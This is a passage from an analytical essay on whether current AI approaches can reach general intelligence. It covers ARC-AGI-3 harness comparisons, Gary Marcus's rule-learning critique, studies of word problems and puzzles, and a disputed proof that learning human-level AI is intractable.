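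With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort hardly affects the score. Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort with the Standard harness. Oddly, with the Standard harness, no reasoning did twice as well as low reasoning. The foundation doesn't explain this. Perhaps a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

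More effort usually made a run cheaper, presumably because a model that figures out a game finishes it sooner. Astra's best run still cost about $342 per game, whereas the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

Astra's efficiency in moves is the more important result for Chollet's theory. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize writes that before the launch it expected action efficiency to "remain a dividing line between humans and AI". It thought that even an AI that solved a game would need much more exploration than a person. It now describes the pattern as closer to all or nothing, because once a leading model figures out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

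The replays partly show how Astra did this. Its notes described the game in its own compact code, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned. One note from a game with a moving character reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus interprets this as symbolic AI. In a separate test that allowed it to run programs, Astra wrote its own software for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it started with a program for finding routes, added others for combat and patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened. The foundation treats that test as a measure of the model plus its tools, since its human testers had no similar tools.

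### Which harness is fairer to compare with a person

The best argument for the Provider Adapter is that people remember what they were thinking. A person who forgot every thought after each move, and had only a few written notes, would find these games very hard, and nobody would take the result as a measure of human intelligence. OpenAI adds that its models keep their reasoning both in training and in its products. Discarding that reasoning therefore tests the models in a condition that users rarely encounter.

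The foundation argues that the Standard harness gives a model everything it needs to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down. The foundation believes a future AGI should manage under these conditions. All models face the same interface, which makes comparisons between companies cleaner. The notes are also readable, whereas the Provider Adapter passes along reasoning that only the developer can see. And engineers designed the summarising of long records, so they may deserve some of the credit for good memory.

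Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported another objection, that Astra's top score relied on a proprietary harness that rival developers can't use. This seems mistaken, or at least out of date, because the Provider Adapter uses whatever memory features a model's developer offers, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon also gained 48 points from it.

The Provider Adapter is fairer for comparing models with people, because the human players could also remember their own reasoning, and these settings give a model no instructions on how to play. The Standard harness measures how well a model can manage with written notes alone, and it remains useful for comparing models. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the Standard harness but trails it by 2 points with the Provider Adapter.

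The choice also matters less than the people arguing about it suggest. Even with the Standard harness, Astra's 62.7% is above the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester. The two figures come from different sets of games, so they don't prove that Astra beats a typical person under the stricter conditions, but the lower score isn't evidence that it does worse either.

### Preparing for the format

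A more serious doubt is whether the models had already practised on games like these. The foundation released three games as a preview in July 2025 and 25 public ones in March 2026, so any company could have built thousands of similar games and trained its models on them. *ARC-AGI-3* lists this as a form of overfitting that official scores should discount where possible. The foundation can refuse to test a harness made for the games, but it can't see what a model was trained on. Its main protection is that the hidden games' mechanics have little in common with those of the public games.

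The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports some evidence of such preparation. Opus 5 was developed after the format became public. Guanghan Ning, who has a private set of interactive puzzle games called Witness, found that Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller there than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on games of the same genre, but the Witness results can't show what Anthropic used in training.

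In Chollet's terms, such training would count as experience and so lower a model's intelligence score, even if its number of moves stayed the same. ARC-AGI-3 counts only the experience a player gets inside the game. People also arrive with years of practice at games and puzzles, which no one has measured either. The test shows that Astra learns a new game of this kind in fewer moves than a person, but not how much of this ability came from practice on similar games.

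### The competition for open systems

The foundation also ran a competition in 2026 for systems that work offline. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, entries had one graphics processor and nine hours. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. Yi-Chia Chen, who won the ARC-AGI-2 contest for the Fields Model Initiative, came second among 4,923 teams, 1.40 points behind. An NVIDIA team came third, almost 12 points behind Chen. Nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offered for a score of 100%.

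The winning score is far from the 12.58% with which Tufa Labs won the preview contest in August 2025. Its program, StochasticGoose, used a small network to predict which actions would change the picture, and explored largely by trial and error. By June 2026 the team was leading with The Duck, a very different system in which an open language model with 27 billion parameters played by writing and running Python code. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-designed tools made the system worse, and that the gains came from showing the model images as well as text and from better base models.

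If the final entry worked in a similar way, a fairly small model with the right software around it did better than Astra had with the Standard harness. The two results can't be ranked against each other because the competition has its own hidden games and its entrants could design their systems for the test. Still, by December a system running on a single machine could close a gap that no company's model could close in the spring.

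### The claim that AGI has arrived

At the launch of Astra in September, Greg Brockman predicted that people would eventually date the creation of AGI to "about this time", adding that "it might be about this model". Live Science notes that other technology executives had recently made similar claims.

Some replies questioned the numbers. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford University, accused OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests with small changes until the score peaks. Among other things, journalists had seen a draft that gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, while the published page gave 99.9%. The discrepancy on this test is harmless, because both scores are in the foundation's table, 98.6% for maximum effort and 99.9% for high effort. OpenAI picked the best of six runs, but the lowest score among the runs with the same harness was 96.7%.

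Broader tests also provided evidence against Brockman's claim. The testing company Artificial Analysis, which combines many benchmarks into one index, gave Astra 61, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did worse than Sol on a benchmark of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, and in customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. If learning unfamiliar games were most of what general intelligence requires, one would expect a jump from 7.8% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 to bring at least some improvement in these areas. The flat index suggests that Astra's new ability was narrower than that score implied.

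The foundation praised the model but did not accept the claim. Its president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra "the best model we've ever tested" in OpenAI's own announcement. In its analysis, the foundation pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. It is working on a successor, ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

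The foundation had warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it would be unfair to say it changed its mind later. Still, it had encouraged people to expect more from the test. In its launch report, it wrote that official scores should help the public sense "how close frontier models are to human-level general intelligence". In April it wrote that AGI will be here "when a system can learn like a human", and presented action efficiency as its first formal measure of learning. Five months later, Astra learned faster by that measure than the median successful player.

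*ARC-AGI-3* also describes the gap between AI and human-level AGI as "definitionally a moving target" that will require new tests as systems improve. The foundation stated only one explicit expectation about that gap, that people would remain more efficient than AI, and it held for less than six months.

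## Familiar problems with the details changed

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who saw symbolic AI in Astra's notes, has long worried about a smaller kind of novelty than an unfamiliar game, such as a familiar problem with different numbers. He argues that a neural network fits patterns within the range of its training examples without learning the rule behind them, so it goes wrong on problems outside that range. For Marcus, the missing ability X is learning rules that hold everywhere.

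### Copying even numbers

Marcus's example dates from 1998. A network receives a binary number, such as 01010, and has to output the same number. All the training examples are even, so they end in 0, while the test uses odd numbers, which end in 1. People find this easy. In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2003) gives a four-digit version and writes that everyone he has asked copies 1111 as 1111. Hardly anyone would answer 1110, but some networks do. That answer fits the training examples equally well, since none of them has a 1 in the last place.

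Jeff Mitchell (not Melanie Mitchell) and Bowers (2021) ran the experiment in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, using a very simple network that connects each of five binary input digits to each of five output digits. They trained it to copy the 16 even numbers from 0 to 30, then tested it on the 16 odd numbers from 1 to 31. Over 100 runs, it correctly copied an average of 100% of the even numbers and 12% of the odd ones.

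The failure follows from the arithmetic of training. Each connection has a weight, which multiplies the input digit on its way to the output. After an error, the training algorithm changes the weight by an amount proportional to

error at the output × value of the input

The last input is 0 in every training example, so this product is always 0, and the five weights leading out of that input keep their random starting values. The correct last output is also always 0, so the other weights learn to keep it at 0 whatever the other digits are. When the network is given 00011, the trained weights put a 0 in the last place, and the last input adds an arbitrary amount to every output. The network gets the last digit right only if one random weight happens to be large enough, and the other four can cause errors in digits it had learned to copy.

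Training on a billion more even numbers would not change those five weights. Adding layers wouldn't help either, because the connections out of the last input would still carry only zeros during training. Marcus's core argument against scaling is that more data of the same kind improves a network inside its training range but may do nothing outside it.

Marcus argues that people learn a rule with a variable in it: for any x, the output is x. Such a rule works equally well for an x nobody has seen before. He and his colleagues found signs of this ability in seven-month-old infants, who listened for two minutes to made-up sentences with a pattern such as "ga na ga". The infants then attended longer to sentences of new words that broke the pattern ("wo fe fe") than to ones that kept it ("wo fe wo"). But Marcus grants that people don't always generalise so freely. In one experiment on pointing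 with a computer mouse, people who received distorted feedback at one or two locations adjusted their aim mostly near those locations.

The copying example is less damaging to neural networks than it looks. Mitchell and Bowers also trained a convolutional network, a standard design for recognising images, and it copied all the odd numbers correctly. It uses the same weights at every position, so whatever it learned from the first four digits also applied to the fifth. Sharing weights restricts the network to fewer functions than the ordinary one can compute, but the restriction helped here because a 1 means the same thing in every position. People bring that assumption to the task, and the ordinary network lacked it. Chollet would call it a prior. Mitchell and Bowers expect that people would also struggle with a symbol they hadn't seen if every position had its own arbitrary symbols, so that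 "!h\*7@" became "8j?:y".

In the same chapter, Marcus argues that some networks do represent rules, and that these networks implement algebraic rules rather than make them unnecessary. A computer copies a number by applying the same operation to each binary digit in parallel, as the convolutional network does. The disagreement is therefore about whether a network's design and training will lead it to the rule.

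Language models also apply the same parameters at every position, so the copying experiment doesn't carry over to them directly, but Marcus still makes the broader claim about them. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, he recalls that the networks in his early experiments generalised a little but "got systematically bad far from the training space", and he thinks unusual cases are still the main weakness of language models. This is hard to test, because nobody knows where a language model's training range ends. Researchers can instead take a familiar kind of problem, change it in a controlled way and see whether the model can still solve it.

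### School word problems

Apple researchers published a test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic*, in October 2024 (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025). They started from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems that need only the four basic operations. They turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. A model that had learned to solve a question should do about equally well on every version, while one that remembered it from its training data should do best on the original.

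Changing the names in the questions made little difference to scores, but changing the numbers often did. Google's Gemma2-9b, a small model, scored 87.0% on the original questions, 88.6% with new names, 83.1% with new numbers and 79.1% with both. The researchers also made some questions harder by adding clauses, such as one describing a further price cut on a phone call.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Same, with two more clauses | Points lost to an irrelevant clause |
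| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma2-9b | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 63.0 |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0% | 82.5% | 53.1% | 57.8 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 32.0 |

The largest losses in accuracy came from adding clauses that sound relevant but change nothing. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The losses ranged from 17.5 points for o1-preview to 65.7 for Phi-3-mini. Showing the models eight worked solutions to the same question, without the useless clause, raised Phi-3-medium only from 29.4% to 30.2%. Oddly, it raised the much weaker Mistral-7b from 16.2% to 62.5%.

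Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. GPT-4o lost only a tenth of a point when names and numbers were changed, so that test was never convincing evidence for this claim about the best models. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post, classes all but one of the open models in the Mirzadeh study as small. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* re-evaluated 20 open models with a method that allows for some questions being harder than others. It found that the drops were often statistically weak and came partly from biases in the dataset, but it also identified some specific ways in which models fail.

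The irrelevant clauses were more serious evidence. Apple did not release those questions, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a replication, used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses for 945 questions. Across all 945, scores fell by almost the same amount as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked whether a sensible reader might think each clause affected the answer. For example, "Though last month they were on sale for €12 each" leaves two possible prices. Only 117 questions had clauses that were clearly irrelevant, and on those the three tested models lost at most two points, which is within the margin of error. One of the three was the version of GPT-4o current at the time of Apple's study, so improvements in models can't be the whole explanation for the smaller drop.

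The replication probably attributes too much of the loss to the questions. A sensible reader wouldn't subtract the small kiwis, because they are still kiwis. Letting a language model decide which clauses are ambiguous is also risky, because it may discard the ones that mislead language models. Opus, as a second judge, kept 36% of the clauses and GPT-5.5 kept 12%, though the losses were indistinguishable from zero with either selection. Neither study tested the questions on people, the obvious way to find out how misleading they are. Even so, a 32-point loss that mostly disappears after the doubtful questions are removed is poor evidence that a model has no grasp of arithmetic.

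### Puzzles of rising size

In June 2025 another Apple team, with several of the same members, varied the size of the problem while keeping its rules the same. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The same method works at every size, so anyone who has learned it can in principle solve the puzzle with any number of disks.

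The other puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks and taking actors and their agents across a river. In the river puzzle, no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the moves.

On small puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both fell to about zero on large ones. As puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although most were well below their output limits. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, accuracy still collapsed at roughly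 the same size.

Familiarity seemed to matter more than length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi nearly every time but failed the river puzzle with three pairs of people, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river puzzles are rare on the web, so few were in the models' training data. Marcus's argument predicts this pattern.

A reply appeared within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, blamed the design of the experiment:

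- **Output limits.** At about ten tokens per move, a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens can write out the solution for 12 or 13 disks at most, and Apple had tested larger towers. Some models also broke off on purpose. One output read "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".
- **Unsolvable puzzles.** With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the river puzzle has no solution, yet the models got zero for not solving it.
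- **Code.** Lawsen asked four models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They almost always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for a precise figure.

Lawsen was right about the unsolvable puzzles. Apple's revised paper drops the river puzzles with six or more pairs, as well as towers of more than 12 disks. But most of the Tower of Hanoi failures came at sizes well below the output limit, starting at seven or eight disks. Lawsen accepts this and thinks the models cut their answers short. That can't explain the wrong moves, because a shortened answer would be incomplete but its early moves would still be legal. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255.

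Random slips don't fully explain the collapse either. Lawsen points out that even a model that gets 99.99% of its tokens right would complete a 10,000-token answer without error only about 37% of the time. But a model that slipped at a constant rate, typically making its first error near move 40, would get through the 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle without error only about 60% of the time, far less often than Claude did. The models of early 2025 evidently became less accurate per move as the puzzle grew, which shouldn't happen to a solver that simply follows a rule.

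The code result shows that the models could state a method that works for any number of disks. But writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, and Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models had probably seen one in training. They compare a model that uses tools to a student who uses software in an exam on integration by hand. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to study how a model reasons unaided, but it matters much less for a forecast of what AI will be able to do, because models can use tools in practice.

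The river puzzle with three pairs is the best evidence left from the study, because it has a short solution and the models still failed to find it. However, those models date from early 2025 and are several generations behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Unreliable or unable

By late 2026, researchers were testing whether the best models could answer easy questions consistently. Google DeepMind launched a benchmark called Humanity's First Exam on 24 November, according to LSDI's *Humanity’s First Exam* (2026). It has 544 elementary prompts, some with images, in 136 families of related questions. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says the benchmark is meant to measure whether models can solve simple tasks, and slight variations of them, every time.

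GPT-6.2 Astra scores 92.4% when every attempt at a prompt must be right and 100% when one right attempt is enough. It got every prompt right at least once, so its errors on these prompts show unreliability rather than inability. Marcus's copying network, by contrast, was unable to do its task. Once trained, it gave the same wrong answer to 00011 every time it was run. Lucky guesses could explain a few of Astra's successes, but they are unlikely to explain how it named a whole row of colours in the right order.

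Occasional slips can explain a score like 92.4%. If a model got a question right 98% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all four of four attempts right only 92% of the time. The same arithmetic makes unreliability a bigger problem in long jobs. At 98% per step, a model would finish a twenty-step job without error about two times in three.

But unreliability is easier to fix than inability. Taking the majority of three answers from the same model would raise its accuracy from 98% to about 99.9% if its errors were independent. The gain would be smaller in practice, because errors on the same question tend to repeat. Repetition doesn't help when the model lacks the ability altogether. This matters for AGI because a missing ability may require a new idea, whereas an unreliable one may need only more checking or better training. Google reports that leading models made significant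 progress on the benchmark in the six months before its launch.

Humanity's First Exam can't settle Marcus's argument, since elementary questions are presumably well inside the training range of a model like Astra. It does count against a cruder version, in which language models fail as soon as someone changes the details of a simple question. Google has invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. If these enter the test, later scores will be a worse measure of how often a model fails on the questions people ordinarily ask.

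### Neural networks with explicit symbols

Marcus's remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbols and rules like those in ordinary computer programs. A symbolic program for family trees might contain the rule "if x is the son of y, and y is a woman, then y is the mother of x". The rule works for any names, including ones nobody has typed in before. Marcus once complained that a language model could have learned that Tom is Mary Lee's son but, without special prompting, fail to work out that Mary Lee is Tom's mother. He took this as a sign that the field needs "genuinely new ideas", perhaps neurosymbolic ones.

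Purely symbolic systems have the opposite weakness. They follow rules exactly, but someone has to supply those rules, and the systems are poor at turning a photograph or a rambling email into symbols. In a hybrid, the network can interpret the messy input while the symbolic part reasons exactly. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) proposed "a hybrid, knowledge-driven, reasoning-based approach" built around cognitive models, which represent how things in the world relate to each other. He offered it as an alternative to general-purpose learning with ever larger training sets and more computing power.

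Hybrids are already common if the term is defined loosely. AlphaZero used a neural network to guide a search procedure that people had programmed. It is also a hybrid approach when a language model writes a program for the Tower of Hanoi and an ordinary computer runs it, since the computer carries out the 32,767 moves by explicit rules. Lawsen's result therefore counts against Apple's conclusion but fits Marcus's remedy rather well.

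Marcus had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he called Astra's compact notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games "*extraordinarily* vindicating". He labelled his comments very tentative. He said "THE key question" was how robust the ability is, and he expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

The notes can also be read as a success for learning. Astra is a trained network, and it wrote them token by token in a shorthand that the foundation had not given it. As Marcus points out, little is known about how Astra works inside, so it could include a symbolic component that engineers built by hand, but nothing in the notes requires one. Models learn from text full of algebra, tables and computer code, and training that rewards a model for solving long problems would tend to favor short, exact notes.

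Marcus has a good case that explicit symbols are useful for this kind of task, and his 2003 chapter allowed for networks that implement rules. But Astra's notes do not support his view that large-scale learning was the wrong way to get symbols. If Astra's very large training run produced them, it did something Marcus had expected to require a different approach. For a forecast, whether training produced the symbols matters more than whether the notes count as symbolic. If training can produce the symbolic part, this obstacle gives no reason to expect a long wait. Otherwise people have to design it, and AGI depends on a line of research that the largest companies have mostly treated as secondary.

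But writing things down in symbols doesn't make the reasoning exact. Unless Astra hands the work to a program, the same network still has to read, apply and update its notes, and it can make mistakes at each step, as the earlier models did with the disks. Astra's efficient play on hidden games suggests that such mistakes are now rare in games of that size. Researchers could test Marcus's question about robustness more directly by making those games steadily larger while keeping the rules the same, as Apple did with its puzzles, until the notes no longer fit on a line or two.

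## A proposed proof that learning human-level AI is intractable

Marcus thinks a different design could supply what large-scale learning lacks. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and five colleagues argue that no design could, because any method would need an astronomical amount of time to learn from examples how to behave like a person. They published what they call a formal proof of this in September 2024. If it is correct, it supports the critics' premises that more scale won't produce general intelligence and that finding something that does will take a very long time.

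In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that the mind is a kind of computation, so a machine could in principle think like a person. They deny that anyone could build one in practice, and conclude that any AI systems made in the next few decades are "at best decoys". Van Rooij was blunter in public, calling the creation of AGI with human-level cognition "impossible" in ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible*.

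### Intractable problems

A problem is intractable if the work needed to solve it grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could handle large cases. Computer scientists usually count a problem as tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. At n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, or some 40,000 years on a machine that does a billion billion steps per second.

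NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. For many of these problems, nobody has found a fast (polynomial-time) method of finding a solution. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most experts believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. The argument here also assumes that methods using random numbers can't solve these problems quickly.

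Theorists prove that a new problem is NP-hard by reduction, which means showing how a fast solver for it would also quickly solve a problem already known to be NP-hard.

### The learning problem

In the paper, an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, wants to build an AI from records of human behaviour. Each record pairs a situation, s, with something a person did in it, b. Both are strings of 0s and 1s, and s is n bits long. The records come from a distribution D, which determines how often each pair turns up. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set that people might show in situation s.

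Ingenia can draw samples from D and has a limit, K, on the length of the program. The task, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A within that limit such that

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the chance that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat that chance. Ingenia only has to succeed with probability δ(n). Both ε and δ can be tiny, as long as they shrink no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, 10 of them are human-like in any given situation, and n is 1,000. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time, so with a margin of 1/n², a program would pass if it were right 1.0001% of the time.

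Van Rooij and colleagues make the problem easier in other ways. The data contain no errors, a suitable program is guaranteed to exist, and Ingenia can use any learning method, even one nobody has invented yet. The programming language must be able to express at least something like simple neural networks or logic circuits. The proof still works if every candidate program runs fast, so the difficulty lies in finding the program.

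### The reduction

In the known hard problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver gets a source of n-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and a size limit k. Either some fast program of length at most k predicts every label correctly, or no program within that limit does more than negligibly better than a coin flip. The solver knows in advance that one of these is true and has to say which.

Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that distinguishing perfect performance from chance performance is NP-hard, which had been an open question for three decades.

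Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction. Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method, M, that solved AI-by-Learning. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as human behaviour, and set K equal to k.
2. Run M on samples from the source, which produces a program.
3. Test the program on fresh samples and count how often it is right.
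4. Repeat this many times, since M may succeed only occasionally, and keep the best program.
5. If the best program clearly beats 50%, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, M will almost certainly find one that beats chance within a manageable number of runs. If no program within the size limit beats chance, M can't return one that does. Running M this way therefore answers Perfect-vs-Chance correctly with high probability. But under the usual assumptions, Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, so M can't exist.

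The reduction shows that every fast learning method fails on some sources of data, even when a short program would predict the data perfectly. It doesn't show that human behaviour is one of those sources.

### The limit on program size

The hard cases in Hirahara's proof are peculiar. When a perfect program exists, it simply adds up certain bits of the string and answers 1 if the total is odd. Hirahara points out that Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations, easily finds a rule that fits the data. The hard part is deciding whether a much shorter program could express the rule.

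Such a rule takes only about n bits to write down, one per position in the string to mark whether the bit there counts. The cases can therefore be hard only if the size limit is below n, which forces the whole program to be shorter than a description of one situation. AI companies don't work under such a limit. GPT-3's parameters, for example, took up far more space than the longest prompt it could read. If allowed a program that size, Ingenia could solve all of these cases by Gaussian elimination.

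Theorists could probably repair this gap. Hirahara notes that they can prove that learning is hard without limiting program size by assuming that certain kinds of cryptography are secure, an approach that dates to Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. Such a proof would rest on a different assumption and would still not be about people.

### Two meanings of the data

The main published objection comes from Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that van Rooij and colleagues give D two meanings. When they introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, D can be any distribution that a fast program could sample from, and their appendix requires M to learn "regardless of the distribution". A method could work well on human behaviour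 and fail on Perfect-vs-Chance without producing a contradiction.

Guerzhoy shows the problem by applying the proof to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing the situations with photographs and the behaviours with labels leaves every step of the proof unchanged, so it would also "prove" that no machine can feasibly learn to classify ImageNet. Neural networks learned to do this in 2012. In theory they could have been very lucky with an intractable problem, so Guerzhoy adds that the same argument would make it intractable to learn even a trivial task, such as deciding whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

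The proof makes no use of the range of situations people can reason about, so that range can't be what makes the problem hard. Van Rooij and colleagues do stress that human abilities work across an unlimited range of situations, and they might answer that sorting photographs is a narrow task by comparison.

The theorem is a worst-case result, and Guerzhoy compares it to SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true. SAT is NP-hard in general, but it can be solved quickly if every clause of the formula has at most two variables. Showing that a particular formula is hard therefore requires examining that formula, and a proof that human behaviour is hard to learn would likewise have to include some claim about human behaviour.

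A single distribution can't be intractable in the paper's sense if a suitable program exists, as the paper assumes, because a "learning method" that ignores the data and prints that program would be very fast. Nobody knows how to write such a method, but in complexity theory it only has to exist. The best defence of the proof is that Ingenia doesn't know the right program in advance, and so needs a method that works for every distribution that human behaviour might have. That seems reasonable, but this set of distributions is much smaller than the one in the proof. It excludes, for instance, those in which people answer every question with the parity of some of its bits.

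Guerzhoy notes that van Rooij and colleagues stress that they restricted D to distributions that a fast program can sample from. He replies that this restriction still allows much behavior that no human would produce, such as strings that break every rule of grammar.

### Repairing the proof

Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour is hard to learn, not that it is easy. He describes three barriers to a better proof.

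First, a mathematical proof about human behaviour needs a mathematical definition of that behaviour, which nobody has. What we know about human behaviour suggests that it has a lot of structure. For example, human chess moves obey the rules of chess, and natural images have regular patterns at several scales.

One could also look for some part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. People can follow algorithms, so perhaps the data include the outputs of algorithms that are practically impossible to infer from examples, like those used in cryptography. But people can do very little of this kind of computation in their heads. If they use pen and paper and the data include their working, the problem may become much easier. If the data leave out the working, the problem may be hard for a reason unrelated to intelligence. For example, no machine could learn to predict messages that someone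 encrypts with a secret random key. And where people do follow complicated algorithms, someone has probably written them as computer code, which could also be in the training data.

The remaining barrier is inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some solutions over others. Chollet's point about the No Free Lunch theorem is that learning depends on suitable assumptions. This counts against van Rooij and colleagues, because a method needs only the assumptions that suit human behaviour. Convolutional networks, for example, learn easily from photographs because their assumptions suit natural images. Researchers may never find equally good assumptions for general intelligence, but the theorem is no reason to think they won't.

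Human intelligence came from a physical process on Earth. Guerzhoy (2026) argues in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that if producing human intelligence were intractable, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place. This argument from evolution counts against the broad claim that human-level intelligence is infeasible to create. It is weaker against the theorem, because evolution did not learn from records of human behaviour and had hundreds of millions of years.

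### AI systems that seem to work

Van Rooij and colleagues expected readers to object that existing AI is already impressive. They reply that such systems appear human-like only because people test them carelessly, and that the systems are wrong in exponentially many situations. They also write that these systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard.

This last claim seems plainly wrong. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ ways to fill 20 characters with letters and spaces. Suppose a billion of them are replies a person might type to some question. Random typing would produce one of these about once in 4 × 10¹⁹ attempts, while an ordinary chatbot does it nearly every time. The theorem sets such a low bar that a capable model clears it easily, which makes the theorem sound stronger but much less believable as a claim about people.

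The failures that careful testers find don't support the claim, because the paper's standard is an average over the situations that D produces. A model can meet that standard and still fail badly on questions chosen to make it fail. KataGo's failure to recognize rings of stones, for example, is a serious flaw, but it hardly affects how often the program plays a sensible move in an ordinary game.

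A better reply is that the situations today's systems handle are still small. Intractability describes what happens as n grows, and van Rooij and colleagues allow that the problem may be solvable for "trivially simple situations". No existing system can refute a claim about all larger n. But the theorem doesn't establish how large n must be before learning becomes infeasible, so it can't show that a day of office work, or a whole career, is too large.

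They also use the theorem to argue against piecemeal progress. If engineers could feasibly build each human ability separately and then combine the parts, they could feasibly build the whole, which the theorem supposedly rules out. So either building some of the parts or combining them must be intractable. The logic is fine, but the argument has the same problem as the original one, because nobody has shown that building the whole is intractable when the data come from people.

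The argument fails because of what it assumes about the data, not because it makes imitating people the goal. One could object that AI doesn't have to imitate people, since AlphaZero didn't and neither definition of AGI requires a system to make human mistakes. This objection is weaker than it looks, again because the bar for imitation is so low. A system that answered most questions well would often say something a person might say, so if the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would rule out that system too.

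### Later developments

Guerzhoy's objection came out in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the proof. Van Rooij and Guest have continued to present the theorem as established. In a 2026 news release from Radboud University, Guest made a separate argument, that predicting what people do isn't the same as explaining it. People could predict the tides from tables long before they knew what caused them. This is a good point about using AI models as theories of the mind, which was the original paper's other subject. It doesn't depend on the theorem, and it doesn't limit what AI can do, because predictions can be useful without an explanation.

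Guerzhoy surveys sceptical arguments and finds that a surprising number amount to the claim that a language model could represent the missing ability but couldn't learn it from a feasible amount of data. Most critics state this claim informally, which makes it hard to check. Van Rooij and colleagues stated theirs precisely enough for someone else to find the gap in their argument.

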